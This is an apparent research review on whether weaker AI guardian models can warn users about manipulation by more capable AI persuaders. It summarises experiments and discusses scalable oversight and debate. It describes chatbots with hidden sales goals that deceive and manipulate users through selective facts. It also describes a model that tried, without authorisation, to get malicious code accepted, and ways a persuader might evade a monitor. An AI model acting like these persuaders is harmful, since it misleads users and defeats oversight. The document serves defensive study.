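# Can a Weaker Guardian Model Protect Users from a More Capable Persuader?

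## What are a guardian and a persuader, and what does "weaker" mean?

A guardian is an AI system that works for a user. It reads what another AI system, the persuader, writes to that user, and warns the user if the persuader seems to be manipulating them. The persuader tries to move the user's beliefs or choices towards a goal of its own, usually one that its operator set. It may well be more capable than the guardian, because its operator can afford a newer model or because running a second top-tier model alongside every conversation costs too much. Whether a weaker guardian can still help the user is one case of a broader problem called scalable oversight, which is how people, or weaker AI systems they trust, can check systems more capable than themselves.

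Suppose someone asks a broker's chatbot which of three funds to invest their savings in. The chatbot's instructions, which the user cannot see, are to sell the fund that earns the broker a high fee, even though another fund has a better expected return. A second model reads the conversation. After each of the chatbot's messages, and before the user answers, it either sends the user a private note or stays silent. A note might point out that the chatbot has praised one fund three times without mentioning its fee.

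Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) built this set-up and tested it on real users in *LLM Wardens*, where they call the guardian a "warden". Their guardian sees the whole conversation but not the chatbot's private reasoning, and it cannot block or edit messages. Most monitors in AI control, the branch of safety research about containing models that may be misaligned, can filter or stop what a model does, but a guardian works only through the user, who is free to ignore it.

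### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Many attempts to change someone's mind deserve no warning, so a guardian needs to distinguish fair from unfair influence. The usual starting point is *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person can, at least in theory, resist. This definition includes manipulation as well as rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It excludes threats.

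Their definition of a manipulative output has three parts. The output is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a behaviour, belief or preference. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. It is also likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. A broker's chatbot deceives if it denies that a fee exists. It may also manipulate without making a false statement, for example by dwelling on how stupid the user will feel if the market rises and they haven't invested.

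A chatbot that says only true things but leaves out the fee is hard to classify. Jones and Bergen (2024) give the selective use of facts as an example where there may be no clear line in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, their review of research on persuasion by language models. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames the client in the same session. Real persuaders mix the two, so a guardian will often have to judge persuasion that contains both.

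Ordinary definitions of lying and deceiving require intent, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. Jones and Bergen discuss an alternative, which is to define deception by how a system's outputs affect people's beliefs. The three-part definition above takes a similar approach, which suits a guardian because it sees only the text. The drawback is that this approach doesn't distinguish a figure the chatbot invented by accident from a strategic lie. The difference hardly matters for the user's savings, but it matters more for what the guardian writes in its note, since "this figure is wrong" is a safer claim than "the broker is lying to you".

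### How strong persuaders are now

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also moved opinions 5.9 points more than canvassers from a British fundraising firm did. In a separate test, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with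 a neutral chat, canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI system about 21 pence more.

Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over a group of specially coached debaters disappeared. The same limits reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims predicted how far opinion moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

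The AI systems in these conversations had instructions to supply information, so the study measures persuasion in the broad sense and provides little evidence about manipulation. Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That drop is somewhat reassuring for political opinions, but less so when someone has been persuaded to invest in a fund, because they have already moved the money.

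Persuasion has much less effect when the persuader has to find its own opening. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot to use in daily life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation allowed it. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. When the researchers expressed the effects as votes on a hypothetical proposal, the eight covert weeks moved about 1 percentage point of votes, which they could not distinguish from zero, and the one open conversation moved 21. On a fuller index of attitudes, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth of the open one.

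Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the message, even after the researchers added features to the platform to encourage talk about economics. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation, perhaps because a typical covert mention ran to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Velez and colleagues point out that they deliberately restrained their chatbot and changed only its instructions, without training it to persuade, so a different chatbot might have a larger effect. They also note that they chose a topic on which opinion should be easy to shift, so the effect might be smaller on other topics.

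Neither experiment is much like the broker. Two others are closer, because in them the user comes to the AI system for help with a choice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 participants discuss hypothetical purchases or emotional conflicts with either a neutral assistant or one that had a hidden goal. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). The rates were about as high when the manipulative assistant had only a hidden goal as when it also had a list of established psychological tactics. The sample is small, and no participant stood to lose anything.

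The stakes were slightly more real in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), where participants picked an eBook that they would receive. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search engine and 61.2% of the time when a conversational model promoted those books.

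People interpret this evidence very differently. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) rates current systems between professional and peak human level at persuasion in laboratory settings, and between the median person and a professional in the real world. He thinks they could soon go well past the human peak, by which he means something like a politician substantially better than Bill Clinton, which would not require hypnosis. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge attempted, without authorisation, to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

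Among the sceptics, Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that although campaigns and intelligence agencies can use this technology, there is still no evidence of it working in the real world. The two camps disagree partly because they define "persuasion" differently. Simon reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect, while Linch counts lying, emotional pressure and misleading selections of true facts.

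The present evidence favours the sceptics on mass politics, and a good part of it comes from the eight-week experiment. But their main argument doesn't apply to the broker's chatbot, because someone who asks it which fund to buy is already attentive and has chosen the topic. The relevant figures there are those for the bookshop and the open conversation. Nobody has measured a persuader far more skilled than humans, so any claim about how a guardian would fare against one is an extrapolation.

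### What a guardian has to do

To be of use, a guardian has to notice the manipulation, explain it, and be believed without raising too many false alarms.

Users need help noticing when a model is steering them. When Salvi and colleagues told the model to conceal its intent, shoppers detected the steering less than 10% of the time. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 13% of participants remarked on signs of an ulterior motive in the manipulative assistant without the list of tactics, and 29% did so when the assistant had the list.

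A bare flag is probably not enough, so explaining is a separate task. Explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the appeal of the promoted books. This suggests that people can know an adviser has an interest and still follow its advice, though the comparison is loose because a seller's label is weaker than an ally's warning. Specific corrections have worked better. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for truth when a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory, but later corrections were able to undo the damage. A guardian that notices the persuasion late may therefore still be useful.

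Users are hard to convince because the guardian is contradicting an assistant they like. About 87% of participants in those financial scenarios called the plain manipulative assistant helpful. Each false alarm also makes users trust the guardian less and does harm of its own. When Wachowiak and colleagues paired their guardian with an honest broker, the guardian sometimes treated the broker's attention to expected returns as a sign of manipulation, and so pushed cautious users to be more cautious than their stated goal justified.

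The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how common manipulation is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of experiments on finance, health and public policy in three countries, separately measures how well a model manipulates and how often it tries. Both matter for a guardian. In the eight-week experiment, the covert chatbot raised its topic in about 3.4% of conversations. Suppose a guardian warned the user in all of those conversations and wrongly warned them in 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 conversations, it would give about 34 correct warnings and 48 false ones, so users could reasonably learn to ignore them.

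### Weaker at what?

In experiments, "weaker" mostly means lower general ability. Wachowiak and colleagues' user study used Gemini 3 Flash as the persuader and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash as the guardian, and for their simulations they sorted models into tiers within each family. General ability is a convenient measure, but it is only one of several differences that could matter, and a guardian that is weaker in one respect may not be weaker in the others.

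Skill at persuading is separate from general ability. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Simon reports that, in their tests, extra training aimed at persuasion mattered more than model size. A broker could therefore train a model of middling general ability to be highly persuasive. The guardian needs this skill in a different form, since it has to recognise a sales technique and be convincing enough in a short note.

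Knowledge of the subject can be enough to determine whether a guardian succeeds. For example, a less capable guardian that has the fee schedule can detect that the chatbot left the fee out, even though a highly capable guardian without the schedule cannot.

A guardian can also be weaker because it has less computing power. A persuader with more could draft fifty replies and send the most effective one, while the guardian reads each message once. But the AI systems beat the debaters largely through speed and volume, where even a small guardian is at no disadvantage to the persuader. Unlike the user, it can read 294 words as fast as they arrive, although checking 37 claims properly takes longer.

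The last gap is in information about the user, and either side could have more. A shop's chatbot may hold a customer's purchase history, while the customer's own guardian may have read their messages for years. So far, such information has helped persuaders surprisingly little. Wachowiak and colleagues gave their persuader the user's personality test scores and answers about their experience with investing, programming and chatbots, and found no significant gain. With 120 participants, the estimates ranged from 19 points worse in one scenario to 20 points better in another, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

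### Debate, judge, consultancy and critic

Much of the research on weak overseers uses a different setup called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a model, reads the arguments and decides. Researchers hope the debater with the true answer can show the judge errors in the other's argument that the judge could not have found alone.

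To test whether the second debater helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from only one AI system and that system may be arguing for a false answer. A user alone with the broker's chatbot is in much the same position.

A critic is a model that tells the judge whether another model's answer is wrong, and why. Of these roles, it is the closest to a guardian, with the user as judge, though the match isn't exact. The broker's chatbot never receives the guardian's notes, so it cannot rebut them as an opposing debater would. An honest debater also starts with an answer to defend, whereas the guardian has to work out from the conversation whether there is anything to object to.

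## What happened when weaker guardians were tested?

A guardian one model generation behind the persuader more than halved the persuader's success with real users. Wachowiak and colleagues found this in a study where they ran an experiment with 120 people and also simulated 16,212 conversations with a language model playing the user. They appear to be the only researchers who have varied the guardian's capability, and nobody seems to have repeated their study yet.

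### The experiment with people

Each participant made four decisions, each during a 9- to 11-turn chat with an AI system. They chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding agent could access while building a simple website, picked a bold or a safe strategy to present to a board, and invested in one of three simulated funds. In each task, one choice was better by design. When the AI system was a persuader, it pushed for the weaker candidate, for access to the participant's whole home directory, for the bold strategy (which the data suggested might pay less) or for a fund with a high broker's fee.

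In two of the four tasks, picked at random, the AI system was honest and had no hidden goal. This gave participants less reason to assume that every chatbot in the study was trying to trick them, and let the researchers see what effect a guardian has when the advice is good. Each participant had a guardian either in all four tasks or in none.

The guardian, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no special training. It was prompted to step in only when it saw clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, guilt, or pressure that grows after the user resists, and to stay silent if a request looked routine or its concerns were speculative. Each note was two or three sentences long and contained one concrete suggestion. For instance, when the broker kept pushing a worse fund, the guardian told one user to "Stick to your calculations on Expected Value". In the board task, it pointed out "guilt and peer pressure"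 in a remark about settling for a runner-up spot.

The persuader got its target decision in 65.4% of cases without a guardian and in 30.4% with one. The drop was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board strategy. In hiring it was only 19 points, which was not statistically significant. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the guardian had no effect.

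Each of these four figures rests on only about 60 conversations, so some of the gap between hiring and the other tasks may be luck. But hiring was also plausibly harder for the guardian. In the investment task it could point to each fund's expected value, and in the file task it could note that a website project doesn't need someone's entire home directory. It had no such check for two CVs with different strengths. An honest adviser would also raise doubts about a favoured candidate, so the persuader's behaviour looked less unusual.

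Nearly a third of guarded users still made the choice the persuader wanted. Some of them might have made it anyway, which the experiment couldn't rule out because it had no condition in which people decided alone.

Participants seem to have liked the guardian. On a five-point scale, they rated it 3.9 for trust, 4.0 for being understandable and 3.8 for reliability, although few of them had used anything similar. This eases the worry, at least for a single session, that users will side with a pleasant chatbot against the guardian criticising it. It also means users are likely to follow the guardian when it is wrong.

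### Guardians of three strengths

The simulations covered 14 decisions, some taken from the human experiment and others new. In one, a sales representative tried to sell a charity a subscription it didn't need, and in another, a senior physician pressed an administrator to move a board member's spouse up the treatment queue. Wachowiak and colleagues used seven model families. In each family, the strongest model played the persuader, the weakest played the user, and the weakest, middle or strongest played the guardian. In the Claude family, for example, Opus 4.6 tried to persuade Haiku 4.5, and the guardian was Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6.

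| Guardian | Persuader's success | Success after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| Weak | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Middling | 12.8% | 4.1% |
| Strong | 10.8% | 3.3% |

The adjusted figures account for differences between scenarios, model families and the simulated users' assigned personalities. In the raw figures, the weak guardian achieved a reduction 89% as large as the strong one's. The difference between the weak and strong guardians was statistically significant, but the middle one did not differ significantly from either.

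The same results look worse for weak guardians if one counts failures. For every four manipulations that succeeded despite a strong guardian, five succeeded despite a weak one, or closer to five for every three on the adjusted figures. That difference might matter to a user who faces persuaders every day.

In the weak condition, the guardian and the user were the same model. That model gave in to the persuader about a third of the time as the user, yet it could prevent most of those failures when it read the same conversation as the guardian. The guardian has no task to complete, the persuader isn't talking to it, and its prompt lists the tactics to look for. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from the guardian's role rather than its ability, which would explain why using a more capable guardian added so little.

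However, the simulations are a poor test of whether a user will believe the guardian. Wachowiak and colleagues compared simulated users with the human participants on the same four tasks and found that the simulated users followed the guardian's advice extremely closely. The guardian's effect on them was similar to its effect on people only in the investment task. If a stronger guardian is better at winning over a doubtful human, that advantage would mostly not show up in these simulations, so the small differences between tiers may understate how much a guardian's ability matters. The researchers recommend using the simulations to stress-test and compare guardians, but not to estimate how easily people are swayed.

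A harder comparison across model families paired the three most successful persuaders (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) with the three most easily persuaded users, and tested the weakest model from each of the seven families in turn as guardian. Every guardian reduced the persuaders' success. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B best balanced stopping persuaders with leaving honest advisers alone. Gemma 3 4B has only about four billion parameters and can run on a laptop, so a user could have it read their conversations without sending them to another company.

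The guardian also reduced the differences between simulated users. The persuader succeeded between 24.5% and 50% of the time without a guardian and between 9.9% and 16% with one, depending on the personality the researchers assigned to the user.

### Does the advice matter, or only the warning?

A guardian gives users specific advice, but its presence also warns them that the conversation might be manipulative. If most of the protection comes from that warning, a weak guardian protects users as well as a strong one, but a printed notice might work just as well.

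Two of the simulated tests bear on this. In one, the simulated user had no guardian, only a prompt telling it to watch for urgency, claims of authority, guilt and flattery, and to ask for evidence. This prompt did fairly well, though several of the guardians did better. In the other, the guardian could send only a notice that the conversation was risky. The persuader's success was 23 points lower when the guardian could write its full message. So the message's content matters a great deal to language models, which take advice unusually seriously. Wachowiak and colleagues did not run either test on people, and say they don't know whether their human participants responded to the guardian's presence, its alerts or its advice.

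Fixed warnings can make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. Reading it reduced the change in their attitudes by about 48%. A longer version, which also revealed the position the model would argue for, did no better.

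The warning has to tell people something they don't know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which an "AI-generated" label made no difference to how far a chatbot moved people's views. At least 98% of participants recognised that they were talking to a chatbot, with or without the label. A notice that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, reduced the shift in attitudes from 12.6 points (with no notice) to 6.3.

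Both of those experiments were about political opinions. A fixed warning did much less in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which is closer to the broker's chatbot. Telling people in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, combined with "Sponsored" labels, lowered the share who chose a sponsored book only from 61.2% to 55.5%.

One possible reason for the difference is that people warned about a political argument can keep the view they already had. People choosing a book or a fund often have no prior view, so they need a reason to pick something else, which a guardian can give them but a warning doesn't. The guardian's 45-point effect in the investment task was much larger than the 5.7 points in the bookshop, although the tasks, models and participants all differed.

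### Other trials of live warnings

The closest thing to a second guardian trial is *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), which tested a browser-based monitor in the form of an animated dog. In the study, 150 people used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers scripted ten manipulative messages into the two chats, including flattery, claims to have human memories and one-sided descriptions of rival products. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, read each exchange. If it detected manipulation, the dog barked, named the suspected type and asked a question to make the user reconsider. The two models have similar ability, so the study tested live warnings but not a weaker guardian.

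Participants who received no intervention followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who received warnings they could dismiss. The difference was clearest in a choice between two hotels, where the chatbot favoured the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the participants with no intervention chose that hotel, but only 13% of those with dismissable warnings did.

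Another group had to type a reply to each warning before continuing, which the researchers expected to work best. This group followed the suggestions 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from the groups with no warnings or dismissable ones. Two more groups had no live warnings but read a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and they followed the suggestions about 60% of the time. Only dismissable warnings clearly worked better than no intervention, and with 30 people in each group, the trial was too small to establish that live warnings work better than a briefing.

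The warnings changed what people did without making them report more manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and dismissable warnings did not significantly raise the rate of flagging. The warnings also didn't lead participants to rate the chatbot as more manipulative afterwards. This hardly matters for protecting users' money, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a guardian that alters decisions in this way is a second layer of persuasion, which someone with bad motives could use to steer people. They want independent audits of both the guardian and the chatbot.

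*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing how much warnings could achieve if the guardian never missed anything. In the study, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice. The chatbot was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief, such as that high-risk investments are the way to manage money. Before each reply, it had to record which manipulative tactic it was about to use, if any. The interface used this record to tag the reply, and users could click to see the tactic, the phrase and the hidden motive behind it. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without the tags, and 3.3 points with them.

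A real guardian can't read the persuader's plans. Smith and colleagues had a separate model label the tactics from the text alone, and its labels matched those of two human annotators barely more often than chance. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the problem is that the categories are unclear. Wachowiak and colleagues' guardian had an easier job, because it only had to decide whether something was wrong and, if so, say what, without choosing from 17 tactics. The 78% reduction with the tags is a rough guide to how much warnings can help if a guardian can reliably detect the tactics. A guardian could conceivably do better, because it can also supply missing facts.

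*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) adds a little evidence on the timing of warnings. In a simulated five-stage scam, participants who received live warnings from a language model, including predictions of what the scammer would say next, became more suspicious than those who got a single alert or none. The experiment did not measure whether anyone handed over money.

### The cost to honest conversations

A guardian can also talk people out of good decisions. When the AI system was honest, participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment made the right choice 8.6 points less often with a guardian than without one. In the simulations, the drop was 14.8 points.

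Some of the human loss did little harm. In the file task, guarded users were less willing to give the honest coding agent access to a folder it had good reason to see, but they rarely refused outright. They usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the specific files or pasting in the text, which adds a minute or two and may even be better practice. In the board task, the guardian moved users towards the better strategy.

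The losses in hiring and investment are harder to excuse. The guardian too often wrongly detected steering when the honest hiring consultant discussed the candidates' trade-offs and when the honest broker showed interest in expected returns. The 8.6-point average loss includes an improvement in the board task, so if all four tasks count equally, the other three must have lost more than 11 points on average.

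Whether this is a good trade depends on how often users meet a manipulative AI system. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 conversations are manipulative. In those 10, the guardian lowers the persuader's success rate by 35 percentage points, so it averts about 3.5 bad decisions. In the other 990, it lowers the rate of good decisions by 8.6 points, so users make about 85 fewer. For the guardian to be worth having, averting a bad decision must matter about 24 times as much as losing a good one.

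| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Bad decisions averted per 1,000 | Good decisions lost per 1,000 | How many times more an averted harm must matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 85 | 24 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 82 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 35 | 77 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 70 | 69 | 1.0 |

If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the guardian's protection outweighs its losses only when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative (the share *p* at which 35.0 × *p* = 8.6 × (1 − *p*)). With the figures from the simulations (22.3 points of protection and 14.8 of loss), that threshold is about 40%.

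These numbers are uncertain because the human experiment included only about 120 honest conversations with a guardian and 120 without. The 8.6-point loss has a margin of error of very roughly ten points either way. The true loss could be close to zero, or it could be twice as large, which would put the break-even share at about a third. The other trials can't narrow this range because none of them included an honest assistant.

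Poonsiriwong and colleagues do at least count false alarms. In the group with dismissable warnings, their guardian caught almost nine of the ten scripted manipulations, but it also raised about four alarms over the 18 ordinary messages. Human coders found anything manipulative in only about 2% of such messages, so most of those alarms were probably mistakes. At the same rate, an honest chat of 28 messages would set off about six false alarms.

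The calculation looks bad for a guardian that is always on, but a user could switch it on only when the other side has something to sell or when a mistake would do serious harm. Manipulation may well be rarer than 1% across all chatbot use, but it is close to 100% among brokers' chatbots instructed to sell a high-fee fund, so a guardian used selectively could be well past the break-even point. Missing an attack is also often much worse than raising a false alarm: giving a malicious agent one's home directory is far more than 24 times as bad as having to paste some text into a chat.

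The guardian also marked each note as medium or high risk. In the simulations, it issued more than twice as many high-risk notes with persuaders as with honest agents, while medium-risk notes were more common with honest agents. Showing users only the high-risk notes should therefore remove many false alarms, but nobody has measured how much protection would be lost.

### What the trials leave out

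Wachowiak and colleagues' study did not test persuaders at full strength. The published prompt limits their messages to two to four sentences, so they could not make the large number of claims that made AI systems more persuasive than expert debaters. They were instructed to persuade but not trained to do it. The prompt also doesn't mention that a guardian is reading the conversation, so they had no reason to word their messages to get past it.

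The capability gap in the human experiment was modest. Some gaps in the simulations were wider, such as the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o mini, but the tier results pool all seven families, so they don't show whether protection shrinks as the gap grows.

Every task also had an answer that the researchers could mark as right or wrong. Many decisions that people now ask chatbots about, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, have no expected value that a guardian could cite. Of the four tasks, hiring was the closest to such a decision, and the guardian helped least there.

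Finally, each participant talked to an unfamiliar AI system for about ten turns. A two-sentence note may not outweigh the trust someone has built in an assistant over months of relying on it. Such an assistant can also spread its influence across many conversations, so that no single one contains much to object to. A guardian instructed not to raise speculative concerns would then stay silent.

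## Is manipulation easier to recognise than to produce?

The case for a weaker guardian rests largely on the idea that spotting manipulation takes less ability than carrying it out. Many everyday tasks are like this. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, and auditors often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. If manipulation is similar, a guardian could be much less capable than the persuader and still protect users. That would be consistent with the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, in which the weakest guardians protected users almost as well as the strongest.

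### Why checking is often easier than finding

Computer science has a precise version of this idea. Suppose you want to find ten people in a school of 100 who are all friends with one another. There are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten, but you can check any one group by asking about 45 friendships, one for each pair. In his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow describes the same problem with 300 Facebook users and says that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

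P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. In the school example, the certificate is the list of ten names. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that checking an answer can be far easier than finding one, but nobody has proved it. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence at 96%.

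A less capable checker can sometimes verify the work of a far more capable finder. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. In 2026, the AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the verification extremely quick, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the formula. A patient student can do part of the check by hand, by putting three different points into the formula and confirming that they all give the same result.

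However, computer scientists or mathematicians chose all these examples because the answers are easy to check. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is probably easier than finding for many of them, but this doesn't show that checking is easy in general.

Certificates also work in only one direction. If no ten people in the school are all friends, there is no obvious short document that proves it. The same limit applies to a guardian. If it writes, "The chatbot told you earlier that there was no exit charge, and it has just mentioned one", the user can scroll up and check. But when it stays silent because it found nothing wrong, the user has nothing to check.

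### Is checking easier when someone wants to fool the checker?

AI safety researchers disagree about how far this intuition extends. Sceptics point out that producing an example can be easier than checking one, as with computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. It is trivial to write a program that prints a single word and stops, but no procedure can work out, for every possible program, whether it halts.

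Defenders of the intuition reply that judging all programs is impossible, but a checker has to judge only the one it receives. It can also reject borderline cases. If someone asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one they receive does, they can ask for a simpler one. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler.

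Sceptics reply that this works only with a cooperative supplier. An adversary will look for a program that seems obviously fine but contains a hidden trick, so the checker has no reason to send it back. Everyday checking also looks harder when mistakes have serious consequences. Peer review is easier than writing a paper partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. An attacker can also concentrate on hiding one flaw, which the defender has to search everywhere to find.

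The defenders' best answer is to add a helper who points out the flaws. It is very hard to tell whether software contains a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm one that someone has pointed out. Programmers hold contests in writing malicious code that looks innocent, and one defender reports that laypeople can understand some of the entries fairly quickly when someone explains the trick. The sceptics reply that juries often fail to work out which lawyer is right, and that people would rarely notice flaws they couldn't recognise even with help. Juries are weak evidence because they can err for many other reasons. The second point is harder to dismiss, although in software an attacker can prove that a flaw exists by breaking into the system.

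As this kind of helper, a guardian has to find what is wrong with the persuader's message, and the user has to confirm it. The defenders' argument gives good reason to think the user can do this when the guardian's note is specific, but much less reason to think a weak guardian can find the problem in the first place. Research on AI debate relies on a related assumption, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

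### What makes manipulation hard to check

The persuader needs only one message that works on one user. It can see from the user's replies whether its approach is working and try another if it isn't. The guardian has to judge whatever arrives, often with incomplete evidence. For example, "There are only a few places left at this price" gives the user useful information if it is true and creates false urgency if it isn't, and the guardian can't tell which from the sentence alone.

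Manipulation has no certificate of the kind that NP requires. El-Sayed and colleagues define it partly by its effect on the person's decision-making, which the text alone can't prove. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that deceptive intent leaves no consistent linguistic markers when the surrounding text is factually accurate, so a guardian can't rely on writing style to detect deception.

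Users learn to distrust a bad adviser only if they find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions, one at a time, with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong model was at least as persuasive as the consistently right one (48% against 38%). Someone who buys a fund may wait years for such feedback, and even then a bad result could be bad luck.

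The guardian has several chances to catch manipulation. If it has a 30% chance of catching each manipulative message, and these chances are independent, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one out of ten. But false alarms add up in the same way. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each message, about 40% of honest ten-message conversations would contain at least one. The chances may also not be independent. If the guardian can't recognise a particular trick, the persuader can use it in all ten messages without being caught.

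The guardian could also reject borderline cases. If it can't tell whether a pitch is sound, it can tell the user so, and the user can ask for a plainer explanation or leave. This does little harm when there are plenty of other funds to buy, but it does more when an honest medical chatbot recommends a treatment that is hard to explain and the patient needs it soon.

A more skilled persuader also doesn't necessarily have an advantage over the guardian. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested five language models in MixTalk, a game with versions about recruitment, insurance claims and used cars. One model, the sender, knows all the facts and chooses which to state and whether to state them truthfully. Another, the receiver, can check a few of the sender's claims and then estimates the facts. Models that did well as senders often did worse as receivers, and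 vice versa. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, and the receivers made their own decisions instead of advising a person. Still, the result suggests that a model can be less persuasive than its opponent but at least as good at seeing through persuasion.

### Three true facts out of ten

Suppose ten facts matter to anyone considering the broker's fund. The chatbot states three, all true: the fund has grown by 9% a year for five years, its manager has two decades of experience, and it has won an industry award. The chatbot leaves out the annual fee, the exit charge, the broker's commission, the loss in the fund's worst year, its poor record against a cheap index fund, the long minimum holding period and the soundness of the bank that holds its assets. The bank's soundness also favours the fund, so four of the ten facts are favourable and six are not.

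A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the chatbot's message, because the problem is how the chatbot selected the facts. A good fund might have eight favourable facts out of ten. There are 120 ways to pick three facts from ten, and all three would be favourable in 56 of them for the good fund and in 4 for the poor one. If the three facts had been picked at random, a buyer who initially thought the two kinds of fund equally likely should become 93% confident that this one was good, because 56 of those 60 favourable selections come from the good fund.

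But the chatbot was told to sell the fund, so it picked favourable facts, and it could have found three about either kind of fund. Its message is therefore equally likely whether the fund is good or poor, and the buyer should still be only 50% confident that the fund is good. A buyer who treats the chosen facts as a random sample will be overconfident by 43 percentage points.

Someone can notice the problem without the persuasive skill needed to compose the pitch. A general warning that the seller chooses which facts to present could stop the buyer from giving those three facts too much weight. Orchinik and Rand included a similar sentence in the paragraph that roughly halved their model's influence. But the warning can't show that the fund is poor, because that requires knowing the other seven facts.

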